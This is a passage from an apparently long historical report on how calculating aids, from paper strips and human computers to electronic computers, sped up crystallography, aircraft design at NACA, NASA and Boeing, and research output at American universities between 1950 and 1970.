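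Crystallographers can get round this by starting from a rough guess. If they guess that the atom is at 0.15 when it is really at 0.167, the waves from an atom there would be 1.2, −0.6 and −1.9. These waves have the right signs, although their heights are wrong. Combining the signs with the measured heights gives a new map that peaks at about 0.17.

In a real crystal, the first guess includes only some of the atoms and gets some of the signs wrong. The resulting map may show more atoms, which give better signs for the next map. Beevers and Lipson (1936), in *A Numerical Method for Two-dimensional Fourier Synthesis*, recommended making successive maps this way, adding more waves as their signs became known. Each new map required doing the whole sum again.

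### Strips of paper

Arnold Beevers and Henry Lipson were research students in Liverpool when they began working on copper sulfate. According to *How did they do that?*, a history from the International Union of Crystallography, Beevers found that adding up 90 waves at one point took about 90 minutes. A map of 1,000 points would have taken about a year.

In December 1933 Lipson saw that they could add the waves in one direction first and then in the other, because

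cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

According to the British Crystallographic Association's *Beevers-Lipson strips*, summing 500 waves directly at 2,000 points takes a million additions. If the waves form a 20 by 25 grid and the points a 40 by 50 grid, Lipson's method needs 65,000 additions for the cosines and about as many for the sines.

The two students also wrote out the values of each possible wave on strips of paper. A strip marked "94 C 1" was for a cosine wave of height 94 with one cycle across the cell. It listed the values for a quarter of the cycle (94, 93, 92, 89 and so on down to 0), and the user got the rest by symmetry. To add several waves, the user laid their strips one below another and added each column, without having to multiply or look up cosines.

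Laboratories around the world bought about 500 sets of strips, and some still used them in the 1970s. Even with the strips, the work was slow. In an exercise described in IUCr's history, two research students took a week to learn the method and make a rough map of one simple molecule.

That map was two-dimensional, like a shadow of the molecule, and in a complicated molecule the shadows of different atoms overlap. A three-dimensional map avoids this but consists of a stack of flat ones. If each layer took three days, 50 layers would take 150 working days, not counting the extra sums for the third dimension. Few crystallographers used three-dimensional data in the early 1950s because the calculations were so tedious, according to IUCr's *Kenneth Nyitray Trueblood (1920-1998)*.

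### Crystallographers and Comrie's machines

By 1939 Comrie had left the almanac office and was running a computing firm in London. He suggested that crystallographers use punched-card machines. *Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison* (Cranswick, 2008) quotes the argument that followed. Beevers objected that the machines were expensive, that results would take days to arrive and that scientists would lose control of their calculations. He wanted to build a special machine that every laboratory could afford. Comrie replied that an investigator should not have to do "an amount of arithmetic comparable with his observations".

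If arithmetic and observation each took half the time, the calculation share *s* was 50%. Even an infinitely fast machine would then only have doubled the pace of work on structures that crystallographers already attempted by hand.

Wallace Eckert had more success in the United States. The chemist Linus Pauling, at the California Institute of Technology, had applied for money to build a mechanical calculator for these sums. Eckert reviewed the application and recommended IBM's punched-card machines instead. According to Cranswick, a synthesis that took several days with strips needed five to seven hours on the machines, which also calculated more points. By 1953 the electronic computer at Manchester University could do a set of calculations in 73 minutes that took 63 hours with punched cards.

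### Penicillin

Dorothy Hodgkin's group at Oxford received its first useful penicillin crystals in the autumn of 1943. According to the Nobel Prize's *Perspectives*, the war had made the drug's structure an urgent question, and chemists could not decide between two possibilities, one with a four-atom ring called a beta-lactam and one without. Hodgkin worked with Barbara Low, Charles Bunn and Ann Turner-Jones.

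*Hodgkin Solves the Structure of Penicillin* (Banks, 2023) credits Hodgkin with being the first to apply a computer directly to a biochemical problem. But this computer was a punched-card machine. In a 1990 interview, *Computing solutions for the structure of penicillin*, Hodgkin recalled that the Medical Research Council paid Comrie's firm £1,000 to prepare the cards for a three-dimensional map. By May 1945, before the cards arrived, her group had already worked out the structure from three flat maps made by hand with paper strips.

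The group didn't want to waste the cards, so it had two three-dimensional calculations done. One started with the atoms where the group believed they were, and the other with some atoms moved to fit the rival structure. The results left no doubt about the beta-lactam ring and gave more accurate atomic positions. The machine usually tracked ships' cargoes, according to a biography of Hodgkin cited by Cranswick. It ran the penicillin calculations at night. The final map covered 108,000 points, according to Oxford's History of Science Museum. The machine confirmed and refined the result but did not speed up the discovery.

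### Vitamin B12

Vitamin B12 was much harder because it has 93 non-hydrogen atoms and chemists did not know all its parts when the work began. White (2014), in *Learning About Being a Scientist from the Vitamin B-12 Structure Collaboration*, reports that Hodgkin's group could locate the cobalt atom by 1950. Cobalt has many electrons, so the waves it scattered gave a first estimate of the phases.

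In *Calculating three-dimensional electron density maps*, also an interview, Hodgkin describes using a slow punched-card machine to make the next maps. The group then turned to a smaller piece of the molecule, the "red fragment", and found about 26 atoms in it. To continue, they had to calculate the waves those atoms would produce. If there were 2,000 reflexions, this would mean 52,000 contributions, and a person calculating one a minute would need about five months for a single round.

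At that point Kenneth Trueblood, a crystallographer at the University of California, Los Angeles, visited the laboratory. He offered free use of the SWAC, an electronic computer belonging to the National Bureau of Standards. Hodgkin's group first tested him with a calculation for another molecule, calciferol. He got it right, so they trusted him with B12.

The collaboration began in 1954. Hodgkin's group sent Trueblood the positions of the atoms, and his team sent back the calculated waves and a three-dimensional map, printed as numbers. Jenny Pickworth copied the numbers onto tracing paper and drew the contours by hand. The first map clearly showed the ring of atoms around the cobalt. The group published the structure in 1955, and Hodgkin said that Trueblood's offer had saved their career.

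The computer did not obviously reduce the number of helpers. White notes that the group's 1954 paper thanked four women who used tabulating machines, and a 1956 paper thanked two men and two women who used an electronic computer. The computer let the group do far more rounds of calculation in the same time.

### Myoglobin

Proteins contain thousands of atoms. In Cambridge in 1936, Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood. John Kendrew joined him after the war and chose myoglobin, a smaller relative that stores oxygen in muscle. History of Information records that Kendrew and John Bennett reported using the EDSAC, Cambridge's early electronic computer, for Fourier syntheses in 1951. But they still had no way to find the phases.

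Around 1953, Perutz found a way to work out the phases of the waves from a protein crystal, by attaching mercury atoms to haemoglobin. Suppose a wave from the plain protein has a height of 1, and the heavy atom adds a known wave of +0.5. If the new height is 1.5, the original sign was plus, and if it is 0.5, the sign was minus. Most protein waves can have any phase, not just a plus or minus sign, so crystallographers need to compare several heavy-atom versions of the crystal.

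Kendrew planned three maps, each more detailed than the last. The smallest distance a map can resolve is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and halving it requires eight times as many reflexions. The figures come from his Nobel lecture, *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins* (Kendrew, 1962), which *Science* published in 1963.

| Map finished | Finest detail | Reflexions | Main computer |
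| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 6 Å | 400 | EDSAC |
| 1959 | 2 Å | Nearly 10,000 | EDSAC II |
| Unfinished in December 1962 | 1.4 Å | About 25,000 | IBM 7090 |

The first map showed the path of the folded protein chain, and the second showed groups of atoms. People could have done the 400-term sum by hand with great effort. The 1959 sum had nearly 10,000 terms, calculated at about 100,000 points. EDSAC II took about 12 hours, excluding the preparatory calculations. Even with Lipson's short cut, a person would have needed to do at least 3.5 million additions. At ten seconds each, that would have taken almost five years of full-time work.

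Computer speed also held Kendrew back at first, because no machine in 1955 was fast enough to add up all 25,000 waves. But the experiments took a great deal of time too. His group grew myoglobin crystals with several hundred heavy-atom compounds to find two or three that worked. For the second map, they measured about a quarter of a million spots on film. At one a minute, that would have taken more than 4,000 hours, compared with 12 hours for the final sum.

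For the third map the group used an automatic diffractometer, which measured the reflexions and recorded them on punched tape for the computer. They also stopped using heavy atoms. The second map had located about three-quarters of the atoms, so a computer could calculate phases from those atoms and improve the phases in repeated rounds. The computer thus spared the group from measuring several more sets of crystals.

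### More structures each year

Electronic computers took time to become common in crystallography. Kendrew noted that other crystallographers took several years to follow his example. Cranswick reports that some three-dimensional calculations waited up to two years for a suitable machine, and that smaller computers began to appear in or near laboratories in the early 1960s.

The Cambridge Structural Database covers small molecules, including those that contain metals, but not proteins. *CSD Publication Year Statistics* (2026), from CCDC, the centre that runs the database, gives yearly counts only from 1965. For 1923 to 1964 it gives a single total of 4,045 structures, an average of fewer than a hundred a year.

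| Year | Structures published | Average atoms per structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965 | 656 | 28 |
| 1970 | 1,268 | 38 |
| 1980 | 4,257 | 50 |
| 1990 | 8,965 | 62 |
| 2000 | 20,098 | 74 |
| 2010 | 42,467 | 76 |
| 2020 | 64,116 | 83 |
| 2024 | 61,927 | 87 |

Output grew by about 13% a year from 1965 to 1980, and the structures also became larger. People could not have done this work by hand. If each structure in 1980 had needed three rounds of the 150-day calculation estimated above, the year's work would have taken more than 7,000 human computers. That is over fifteen times as many as the Mathematical Tables Project had at its height.

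It is harder to say how much of the growth computers caused. The early total hides any growth before 1965, so the figures do not show whether output jumped when computers arrived. They also do not show how much the number of crystallographers grew. Growth slowed to about 8% a year from 1980 to 2000, although computers kept getting much faster.

Other improvements came at the same time. Automatic diffractometers replaced much of the hand measurement, and synchrotrons, which were powerful new X-ray sources, helped with large molecules. Beevers and Lipson (1985) point out in *A Brief History of Fourier Methods in Crystal-structure Determination* that heavy-atom techniques and *direct methods* for finding the phases developed alongside digital computers.

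Direct methods use the fact that density is never negative and is concentrated in separate atoms, which makes some combinations of phases more likely than others. In the one-dimensional example, the product of the three signs is probably positive, which leaves four of the eight combinations, including the correct one. A real crystal has many overlapping rules like this, and programs such as MULTAN and SHELX-76 could work through them. Cranswick credits such programs with letting non-experts solve structures. Computers therefore took over some of the crystallographer's expertise as well as the arithmetic, and part of the credit for direct methods belongs to them.

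Even so, this is stronger evidence that computers sped up science than the firing tables or the almanacs. Each structure is a new scientific result, and crystallographers produced the same kind of result before and after computers. This evidence also fits the statistical finding that fields heavy in calculation gained most from computers. It is strongest for small molecules, which usually form good crystals, though some still caused trouble. Watkin (2012), who worked on a program meant to solve and refine structures automatically, recalls that it "ground to a halt" whenever the atoms in a crystal were disordered.

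Proteins took much longer. Clare Sansom writes in *Chemistry World* that an anniversary volume on crystallography in the early 1960s could include only two protein structures, haemoglobin and myoglobin, and that more only "began to trickle out" in the later 1960s and 1970s. Computers were improving rapidly in those years, but researchers still had to grow good crystals and find heavy atoms that would attach in the right places. Kendrew said in 1962 that a general solution to the heavy-atom problem would open up the field more than any other single factor. By 2014, crystallographers had solved just over 90,000 structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, according to White. The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971 to collect such structures, received more than 20,000 in 2025, CSA Trust reports, though not all of them came from X-rays.

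## Aircraft and spaceflight calculation at NACA and NASA

Aircraft engineers, like many crystallographers, at first did their own arithmetic. The Langley laboratory in Virginia was the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of the new National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) in 1958. Engineers there began handing their arithmetic to lower-paid human computers in 1935, and electronic computers took over most of it in the 1950s and 1960s. Two measures of the pace of airliner development are the number of wing designs a manufacturer tested in wind tunnels for each new airliner and the years it took to bring the airliner into service.

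### Reading the wind-tunnel records

Langley's computing pool began with five women. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) reports that Langley had 75 computers by 1942 and had trained about 400 by 1946. By then Virginia Tucker, a former high-school teacher and one of the first five, was in charge of all the computers. The main wind tunnels and research divisions had their own computing sections, and the central pool helped wherever there was too much work.

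Engineers designed wings largely by trial. They tested a scale model in a wind tunnel, changed one feature slightly and tested it again, repeating this until further changes stopped helping. Tubes ran from points on the model to a board of manometers, where the height of the liquid in each manometer showed the pressure at one point. A camera photographed the board, and human computers read the heights from the film, did the calculations and plotted the results.

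Suppose that air flows past the model at 100 metres a second. Half the air's density times the square of its speed is about 6,000 pascals, which engineers call the dynamic pressure. If one tube shows a pressure 3,000 pascals below that of the undisturbed air, the computer writes down

pressure coefficient = −3,000 / 6,000 = −0.5.

At speeds well below that of sound, this figure stays about the same for a larger wing or a faster flow, so engineers can apply it to a real aircraft. The computer repeats the calculation for points along the top and bottom of the wing and plots two curves. The area between the curves gives the upward force on that part of the wing. Physics Today's *What It Took to Be a NASA Computer* reproduces pressure plots from a test plane flying at 901 kilometres an hour.

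A model with 50 pressure points, tested at 20 angles and 5 speeds, would produce 5,000 readings. One person working through them at one a minute would need about two weeks. The engineers needed the results to decide what to test next.

### What the pool saved the engineers

The best evidence of the time saved is a memo from April 1942, in which R. H. Cramer, the aircraft maker Curtiss's representative at Langley, advised his company on setting up a similar group. Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* (2018), which draws on the historian Paul Ceruzzi's study of the memo, explains that work tended to pile up when engineers did the calculations themselves. The engineers felt that repetitive arithmetic wasted their experience, and admitted that the women did it faster and more accurately. According to McLennan and Gainer, the human computers could do more in a morning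 than an engineer working alone could in a day.

Human computers also cost less than engineers. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year, while a junior engineer started at $2,600. Many of the women later said that Langley often hired similarly qualified men as junior engineers. If computers did in half a day what took engineers a full day, calculations that cost $100 in engineers' pay cost less than $28 in computers' pay.

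How much the engineers benefited depended on the calculation share *s*, which the published accounts of the memo do not give. If *s* was 50%, an engineer who handed over all the calculating could take on twice as many projects. Each project would still take three-quarters as long as before, because the computers needed half the time the engineer had needed for the calculations.

Cramer was reporting what people told him, not the results of a timed trial. But an internal memo from 1943, described in NASA's guide to its archives, suggests that the women did the work well. Some men resented the idea of supervising them, yet many of the women received "Excellent" ratings, and Langley's managers were getting requests for more of them.

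Engineers had already handed much of their arithmetic to human computers, which limited what electronic computers could later do for them. The machines could still produce results sooner and save the human computers' wages.

### The West Area Computers

During the 1940s Langley began hiring Black women with college degrees and placed them in a segregated section, the West Area Computers. Miriam Mann, who had a chemistry degree, joined in 1943. Like every Black recruit, she first had to take a chemistry course at the nearby Hampton Institute. In the cafeteria she found a sign reserving tables at the back for "colored" staff. Another woman was hired for a job in the chemistry division, but Langley sent her to the West Computers because it did not employ Black people in that job.

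The West Computers did the same work as the white computers, and some joined other sections when those needed help. Margot Lee Shetterly told their story in her 2016 book *Hidden Figures*. She could name almost fifty Black women who had worked at Langley as computers, mathematicians, engineers or scientists between 1943 and 1980, and she thought that more research would find another twenty (quoted in Petzold, 2016, *Reading Margot Lee Shetterly’s “Hidden Figures”*).

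### People and machines side by side

NACA acquired a large calculating machine from Bell for Langley in 1947. It calculated with relays, although McLennan and Gainer call it electronic. A group of human computers led by Sara Bullock programmed the machine to solve equations for airflow near the speed of sound. NACA's Ames laboratory in California set up an electronic computing unit in 1952, and Amelia Reid moved there from the human computing team, according to the Online Archive of California. A photograph from March 1957, published in *Space History Photo*, shows a man and a woman using an IBM 704, an early mass-produced electronic computer, for aeronautical research.

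Calculation occupied a small share of Langley's staff. The laboratory had 3,220 employees in 1945, and the 400 women it had trained would have made up about 12% of them even if all were still there. By that measure, instant calculation would have made the laboratory only about 14% faster. The possible gain was larger, as at Los Alamos, because engineers were waiting for one set of results before they planned the next test.

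People worked alongside the machines for many years. The best-known example is Katherine Johnson's check of the calculations for John Glenn's 1962 flight, the first American orbit of the Earth. Johnson had joined the West Computers in 1953 and moved to the Flight Research Division within weeks. For Glenn's flight, NASA linked tracking stations around the world to IBM computers in Washington, Cape Canaveral and Bermuda. The astronauts did not fully trust the computers, which NASA describes as "prone to hiccups and blackouts". As Johnson remembered it, Glenn asked the engineers to "get the girl" to run the same numbers through the same equations on her desk calculator, and said he would be ready to go if she found them good.

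Her check could reveal a programming mistake or a machine fault, but not a mistake in the equations, because she used the same ones. She did this work before the flight. Once Glenn was in orbit, the machines had to process new tracking data faster than a person with a desk calculator could.

### The work that machines created

The machines needed programmers and operators, and somebody still had to convert measurements into machine-readable form. The National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing* notes that electronic computing was so new that it had no workforce. Human computers were an obvious source of staff, since they already knew how to break a problem into steps and check the results. Sheryll Powers worked for decades at NASA's flight research centre in California. In *A Biased Historical Perspective of Women in the Engineering Field at Dryden*, she names the centre's growth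 and the need for programming knowledge as the two main influences on women's working conditions there.

Aircraft and missile companies needed the same skills. The Computer History Museum's *Math Miracles for Missileers* describes how Bob Bemer, a programmer who had joined Lockheed, had to install its new IBM 650. He travelled across the country to test it at IBM's factory before Lockheed could use it. The Army's ballistics laboratory found in a survey (BRL, 1961) that the missile contractor Avco was using an IBM 704 for trajectories, airflow, heat transfer and stress analysis, each of which needed its own programs.

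None of these accounts compares the cost of programming with that of the machines. Comrie's estimate of how much preparation his almanac machines needed would be a poor guide to programming costs, because programmers could reuse their work.

The job title lasted longer than the hand calculation. Christine Darden had studied programming at college before she joined Langley in 1967. NASA's *Christine Darden* says she entered a pool of "human computers" who wrote complex programs and did calculations for engineers. McLennan and Gainer say that human computers worked at Langley into the 1970s, and a NASA photo caption says the 1980s. These dates probably describe the name of the job more than the work, so they are not good evidence that machines were slow to take over the arithmetic.

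### Where the computers went

One of the few complete records is a memo of 5 May 1958, in which Langley's associate director dissolved the West Area Computer Unit and listed where each of its ten remaining members would go (Thompson, 1958, *Memo from NACA Associate Director Floyd L. Thompson*). Nine went to research groups, five of them to groups that ran particular wind tunnels or jets. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led the unit, went to the Analytical Computing Branch. Nobody on the list lost her job that day. Thompson did not give their new duties, so some may have continued the same calculations in their new groups. The list also omits everyone who had left the unit earlier.

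Some of the women moved into better jobs. Vaughan became a programmer, and Mary Jackson, another West Computer, became an engineer. Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"* reports that former West Computers included Langley's first Black managers. But Darden spent five years computing and programming without a promotion before she transferred to research on sonic booms. She later earned a doctorate and became an engineer in supersonic aerodynamics.

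No published total shows how many of the 400 women became programmers or engineers, or how many left the field. Beverly Golemba's 1994 manuscript, *Human Computers: The Women in Aeronautical Research*, is based on interviews with thirteen women, whom the archive guide *Beverly E. Golemba papers* lists by name. They include Jackson, Vaughan and Helen Willey, who worked at Langley for decades. Historians can find such women much more easily than those who left after the war, so the interviews probably make the outcomes look better than they were. Langley did not make women resign when they married, which was unusual at the time, but the 1943 memo listed some of its staff as "terminated for pregnancy".

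Human computers could move into more skilled work, and Langley found other places for the last members of at least one unit, but the evidence does not show that most computers moved up. Most had degrees, which helped. Prony's adders or the relief workers in New York would have found the move much harder.

### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Electronic computers also began to replace some wind-tunnel tests. *Computational fluid dynamics* divides the air around an aircraft into a grid and calculates the flow from point to point. Designers can try a new wing shape without building a physical model of it.

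Michael Garrett, who was responsible for aircraft performance at Boeing, told a Senate subcommittee that the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels before it settled the design of the 767 in 1980 (*Testimony of Michael Garrett*, 2006). For the 787, about 25 years later, it tested 11, or 86% fewer. Garrett said the 11 wings also took fewer people and less time to design, but he did not give figures for either.

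Boeing's other counts differ. Boeing (2003) said it had tested more than 50 wings for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the new aircraft. The Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009) quotes a Boeing engineer who gave about 77 for the 767 and seven for recent models such as the 787. Boeing may have counted small variants of a wing differently each time. It was also using government supercomputers when the engineer spoke, which gave it a reason to present them favourably. Still, even the smallest drop, from 50 to 12, is about three-quarters.

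Tunnel testing fell much less, by about 50% according to the same engineer. If wing tests also fell by half, each wing in the tunnel got about five and a half times as much testing as before by his counts of 77 and seven wings, or about twice as much by the counts of 50 and 12. Engineers also used the computers to examine more conditions. For the 707, in the 1950s, they could handle six or seven *load cases*, combinations of forces that the structure has to withstand. By 2009 they were simulating thousands.

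None of this brought airliners into service sooner. Boeing launched the 767 in 1978 and airlines were flying it in 1982, while the 787 took from 2004 to 2011. The 787 was a more ambitious aircraft, built largely from carbon-fibre composites, and much of its delay came from problems with suppliers and assembly, which faster aerodynamic calculation could not fix. Faster calculation helped Boeing design a better wing with fewer models, but wing design was not the slowest part of developing the aircraft.

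### Why the tunnels stayed

The ENIAC's designers expected fast computers to make some wind-tunnel tests unnecessary, and they were right for many wing shapes. But Garrett told the senators that Boeing would never eliminate tunnel and flight tests, because computers still could not simulate some flight conditions well.

Take-off and landing are especially difficult to calculate. The pilot extends flaps and slats from the wing, and air rushes through the gaps between them. Viscosity slows a thin layer of air close to each surface, and the flow may break away from the wing and reduce the lift. Small errors in calculating these layers can change the answer a great deal. Noise is even harder to calculate, because a program has to follow very short sound waves over a long distance, which takes an enormous grid. Garrett thought a full calculation of an aircraft's noise was probably decades away.

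A wind tunnel can also produce many results quickly once the model is ready. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Boeing Uses Jaguar to Validate Aircraft Modeling Applications* (2011) reports that a supercomputer could calculate the steady flow around an aircraft with its flaps out in as little as two to four hours, about ten times faster than Boeing had managed on smaller machines. At three hours each, 1,000 combinations of speed, angle and flap setting would still take 125 days to calculate one after another. In a tunnel, the crew can tilt the same model slightly and take the next reading.

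Tunnel results need correcting too, because air flows differently around a small model than around a full-sized aircraft. Engineers describe the difference with the *Reynolds number*, which rises with size, speed and air density. One set of tunnel tests for the 777 reached Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million, compared with 40 to 50 million in flight, so Boeing had to extrapolate. Computed flows can help with this, and tunnel tests reveal errors in the computed flows. According to Boeing (2014), the high-speed tunnel tests of the 777X that it began in 2014 were partly to check its computer predictions.

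## Measured effects at American universities, 1950 to 1970

None of the six cases shows how the same scientists would have done without an electronic computer. American universities allow a better comparison, because they got their first machines at different times over nearly twenty years. In their 2026 working paper *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi estimate the effect of computers by comparing universities that had one with those that did not yet. They measure the pace of science mainly by the number of papers published and the citations per paper. The figures may still change, although they gave the same main results in slides dated 13 May 2026.

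### The installation record

The two economists had to build the record of installations themselves. They used 24 sources (old magazine lists, government inventories and other surveys), which often listed the same machine year after year. They merged the entries for 184 universities, including all the main research ones, into 2,200 installations up to 1971. Documents give the installation date for 74% of these. For the rest, they used the first year in which a survey listed the machine, which may be later than the true date. To check the dates, they searched published papers for the names of particular machines, such as Northwestern University's IBM 650, and found that the first mentions closely matched the recorded dates.

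The first of the 184 universities got electronic computers in 1951, and all of them had one by 1969. Adoption took this long mainly because of cost. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars, so getting one depended largely on finding a donor or a grant. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. The IBM 650, a cheaper machine that came out in 1954, was the first computer at 49 of the universities.

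Researchers without a computer on campus could make little use of one elsewhere. In 1965 Oregon State University told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that its staff could send data to a machine in Los Angeles for at most an hour and a half a day. Several staff had travelled there to correct their programs. Access within a university was much easier, because about half of all the machines were in centres that served the whole campus.

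Aldighieri and Malpassi matched the installations to about 650,000 papers from 1940 to 1970 in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Only about 10% of the catalogue's papers from those years name the authors' institutions, so the sample leaves out much research, probably including some from these universities.

### Numerical intensity

The economists also needed to know which fields had the most use for a computer. They measured each field's *numerical intensity*, the share of its papers from 1940 to 1944 that mention manual or mechanical calculation, by searching for terms such as "computed by hand", "desk calculator", "punched card" and "slide rule". A field that happened to boom in the 1950s might have bought more computer time as a result, but this could not affect a measure based on papers from the early 1940s.

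The list of terms also includes "differential equation", "least squares" and "sample size", which can appear in a paper that involved little arithmetic. The measure therefore reflects how mathematical a field was as well as how much its researchers calculated.

Even so, numerical intensity predicts later computer use well. Differences in it account for 72% of the variation in how often papers mentioned computers in 1960–64 across OpenAlex's 26 research fields, and 36% across its 252 subfields. The prediction works best in the physical sciences, which here include engineering and mathematics, and in the social sciences, but works poorly in the life and health sciences.

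Researchers began using computers almost at once. Ten years after installing its first computer, a university was publishing about 25 more papers a year that mentioned computers than it would have without one, or about a tenth of its average searchable output. The most common uses were solving equations numerically (22%), simulation (21%) and statistics (19%).

### Comparing the gaps

Universities that got computers early may have been growing faster anyway, so simply comparing them with the others could mislead. This table uses invented figures to show how the economists dealt with this problem. University A installs a computer in 1955, and University B has none until 1966.

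| University (invented) | Subfields | Papers in 1954 | Papers in 1964 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, with a computer from 1955 | Calculation-heavy | 200 | 330 | × 1.65 |
| A, with a computer from 1955 | Other | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| B, without a computer | Calculation-heavy | 100 | 110 | × 1.10 |
| B, without a computer | Other | 100 | 100 | × 1.00 |

One way to read the table is the *level comparison*, which economists call difference-in-differences. It compares each kind of subfield at A with the same kind at B. The growth factor for calculation-heavy subfields was 1.65/1.10 = 1.5 times as large at A as at B, and for the others it was 1.25 times as large. If the computer caused the whole difference, it raised output by 50% in the first group and 25% in the second. But A may also have received a large grant or hired more staff in those years, which could explain some of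 the difference.

The other way, called the *gap comparison* or triple difference, is to compare the gap between the two kinds of subfield at A with the same gap at B. At A, the calculation-heavy subfields ended up with 330/250 = 1.32 times as many papers as the others. At B the figure was 1.10, so part of A's gap would have opened without a computer. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so the computer raised calculation-heavy output by 20% relative to the rest. A grant that helped all of A's subfields equally would not affect this result, because it would raise both of A's paper counts by the same proportion. For the same reason, the gap comparison leaves out any benefit the computer gave to all subfields.

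The gap comparison assumes that without the computer, A's gap would have changed in the same way as B's. In the real data, the gaps averaged close to zero before installation, which supports this assumption but does not prove it.

Aldighieri and Malpassi apply both methods to all 184 universities, for each year before and after installation. To estimate the effect ten years after installation, they have to compare universities that installed a computer with universities that still had none ten years later. Every university had one by 1969, so they can do this only for universities that installed a computer by 1958. The ten-year figures therefore compare some of the first universities to install a computer with some of the last, and these groups probably differed in other ways too.

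### More papers, and more citations for each

Both methods find larger gains in the subfields that had relied most on calculation.

| Comparison | Subfields | Publications | Citations per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap, after ten years | Physical sciences, calculation-heavy relative to others | +15% | +22% |
| Gap, after ten years | Social sciences, calculation-heavy relative to others | +10% | +32% |
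| Level, before and after installation | 90th percentile of numerical intensity | +31% | +51% |
| Level, before and after installation | 10th percentile of numerical intensity | +17% | +24% |

In the gap comparison, a subfield counts as calculation-heavy if its numerical intensity is above the median for its branch of science. The level comparison pools the physical and social sciences. A subfield at the 90th percentile had higher numerical intensity than 90% of the subfields.

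The two sets of results are consistent. Dividing 1.31 by 1.17 gives a relative gain of 12% in publications, close to the 15% and 10% from the gap comparison. The same calculation for citations gives 22%. However, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because both methods use the same papers and installation dates.

The 17% gain at the 10th percentile is harder to explain, because these subfields had used little calculation in the early 1940s, and such subfields tended to mention computers least often later. Some of their researchers surely benefited from the machines, but part of the gain may come from universities growing for other reasons. If so, the 31% figure is too high by a similar amount. The gap comparison removes growth that all subfields shared, so its figures of 10 to 15% are the safer estimate of how much computers increased the number of papers. A 15% gain over ten years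 is about 1.4% a year.

The increase in citations matters because cheaper calculation could have led to more papers of lower value. Aldighieri and Malpassi argue that quantity and quality rose together because computers opened up research that scientists had long wanted to do. Weather forecasting and protein crystallography fit this account, since scientists in both fields had the equations long before they had the computers. However, a university that used its new computer to attract better researchers would show the same pattern.

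Gains were smaller for the most-cited papers. Ten years after a university installed a computer, its calculation-heavy subfields in the physical sciences had about 2% more papers among the most-cited 1% of their subfield and year, relative to other subfields. This estimate is imprecise because such papers are rare in any one subfield at one university.

### Papers that used computers

The economists also found that papers mentioning computers received about 20% more citations than other papers by the same author, after allowing for the year, topic, university, number of authors and NSF grants. These papers were also nearly 50% more likely to be among the most-cited 1%, a chance of about 3% instead of 2% in this sample. The extra citations went to papers that used a computer as a tool. Papers about hardware or software received fewer citations than comparable papers.

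This difference does not isolate the computer's effect, because people who used computers were already publishing over a fifth more papers than their colleagues before their universities had one. Comparing papers by the same author corrects for much of this, but researchers would probably have saved scarce machine time for their most promising problems, and papers on those problems might have done well without a computer.

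Aldighieri and Malpassi had a language model describe the purpose of about 21,000 citations, then sorted the descriptions into groups. Later authors cited computer papers more often than similar papers as the source of a method or concept, and less often as evidence for an established fact. This difference explains only about a tenth of the extra citations, but it suggests that many of the papers mattered because they gave other scientists a way to solve a problem, as the 1953 Monte Carlo paper from Los Alamos did.

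### Old ideas and new methods

If scientists had been waiting for machines, computer papers should cite older work that few people had been able to use. The economists found signs of this. The oldest reference in other papers was about twenty years old on average, and in computer papers it was 1.3 years older. The newest reference in computer papers was slightly more recent than in other papers.

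Part of this pattern probably comes from longer reference lists. Computer papers had about two more references each, in a sample where the average was five or six. If we pick seven people from a crowd instead of five, the oldest is likely to be older and the youngest younger. The economists' comparison of reference ages does not adjust for list length.

A measure of dormancy gives better evidence. Researchers who study science call a paper a *sleeping beauty* if it attracts few citations for years and then suddenly becomes popular. The measure scores a paper by how far its yearly citations fall below a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year. Suppose a paper receives no citations in its first year and peaks at 20 in its tenth. Steady growth would give it about 9 in its fifth year, so receiving only 1 that year would add a lot to its score.

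The works that computer papers cited had an average score about 20% higher than the works that other papers cited. A longer reference list would not by itself raise the average, so Aldighieri and Malpassi have reasonable evidence that computer users revived neglected work. But some of that work may have been old mathematics that people needed for writing programs, rather than work on scientific problems that could not be solved without a computer.

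Computers also changed the kinds of research that universities published. The economists sorted about 269,000 papers from 1951 to 1969 into empirical work, theory, methods, simulation and other papers. After a university got a computer, the share of empirical papers fell, while the shares of methods and simulation papers rose. The share of theory papers may also have risen, but that estimate is imprecise. The number of empirical papers kept growing, so computers did not displace experiments and observation. Simulation papers made up only about 1% of all papers in the period.

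In titles and texts, words such as "algorithm" and "programming" became more common in methods papers, and mentions of plasma became more common in theory papers. Physicists already had equations for plasmas, which are electrically charged gases, but often could not solve them by hand. Empirical researchers used computers to process measurements, such as recordings of children's heartbeats used to screen for heart disease.

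Some of the growth in methods was work on computing itself, such as a paper on how to build a compiler, the program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Such papers helped other scientists only if somebody used the result. The classification is also somewhat uncertain. A language model sorted 177,243 papers from their full text, and the economists trained a second program to copy its decisions. The second program scored 0.825 out of 1 in a test of its agreement with the first model, not with human readers.

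### The life and health sciences

The results for the life and health sciences are inconclusive. The gap comparison works only if numerical intensity predicts which subfields will use computers, and in these sciences it barely does. Few papers in any of their subfields mentioned calculation in the early 1940s, so the calculation-heavy half of the subfields differed little from the other half. Researchers in these sciences also adopted computers more slowly.

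Most of the estimates are close to zero or too noisy to interpret. In the life sciences, some of the gaps were already changing before the computers arrived, which violates the method's main assumption. These results don't show that computers did little for biology or medicine. Hodgkin's work on vitamin B12 and Kendrew's on myoglobin depended heavily on electronic computers, but a few such projects would hardly change the average for a whole science.

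### More researchers

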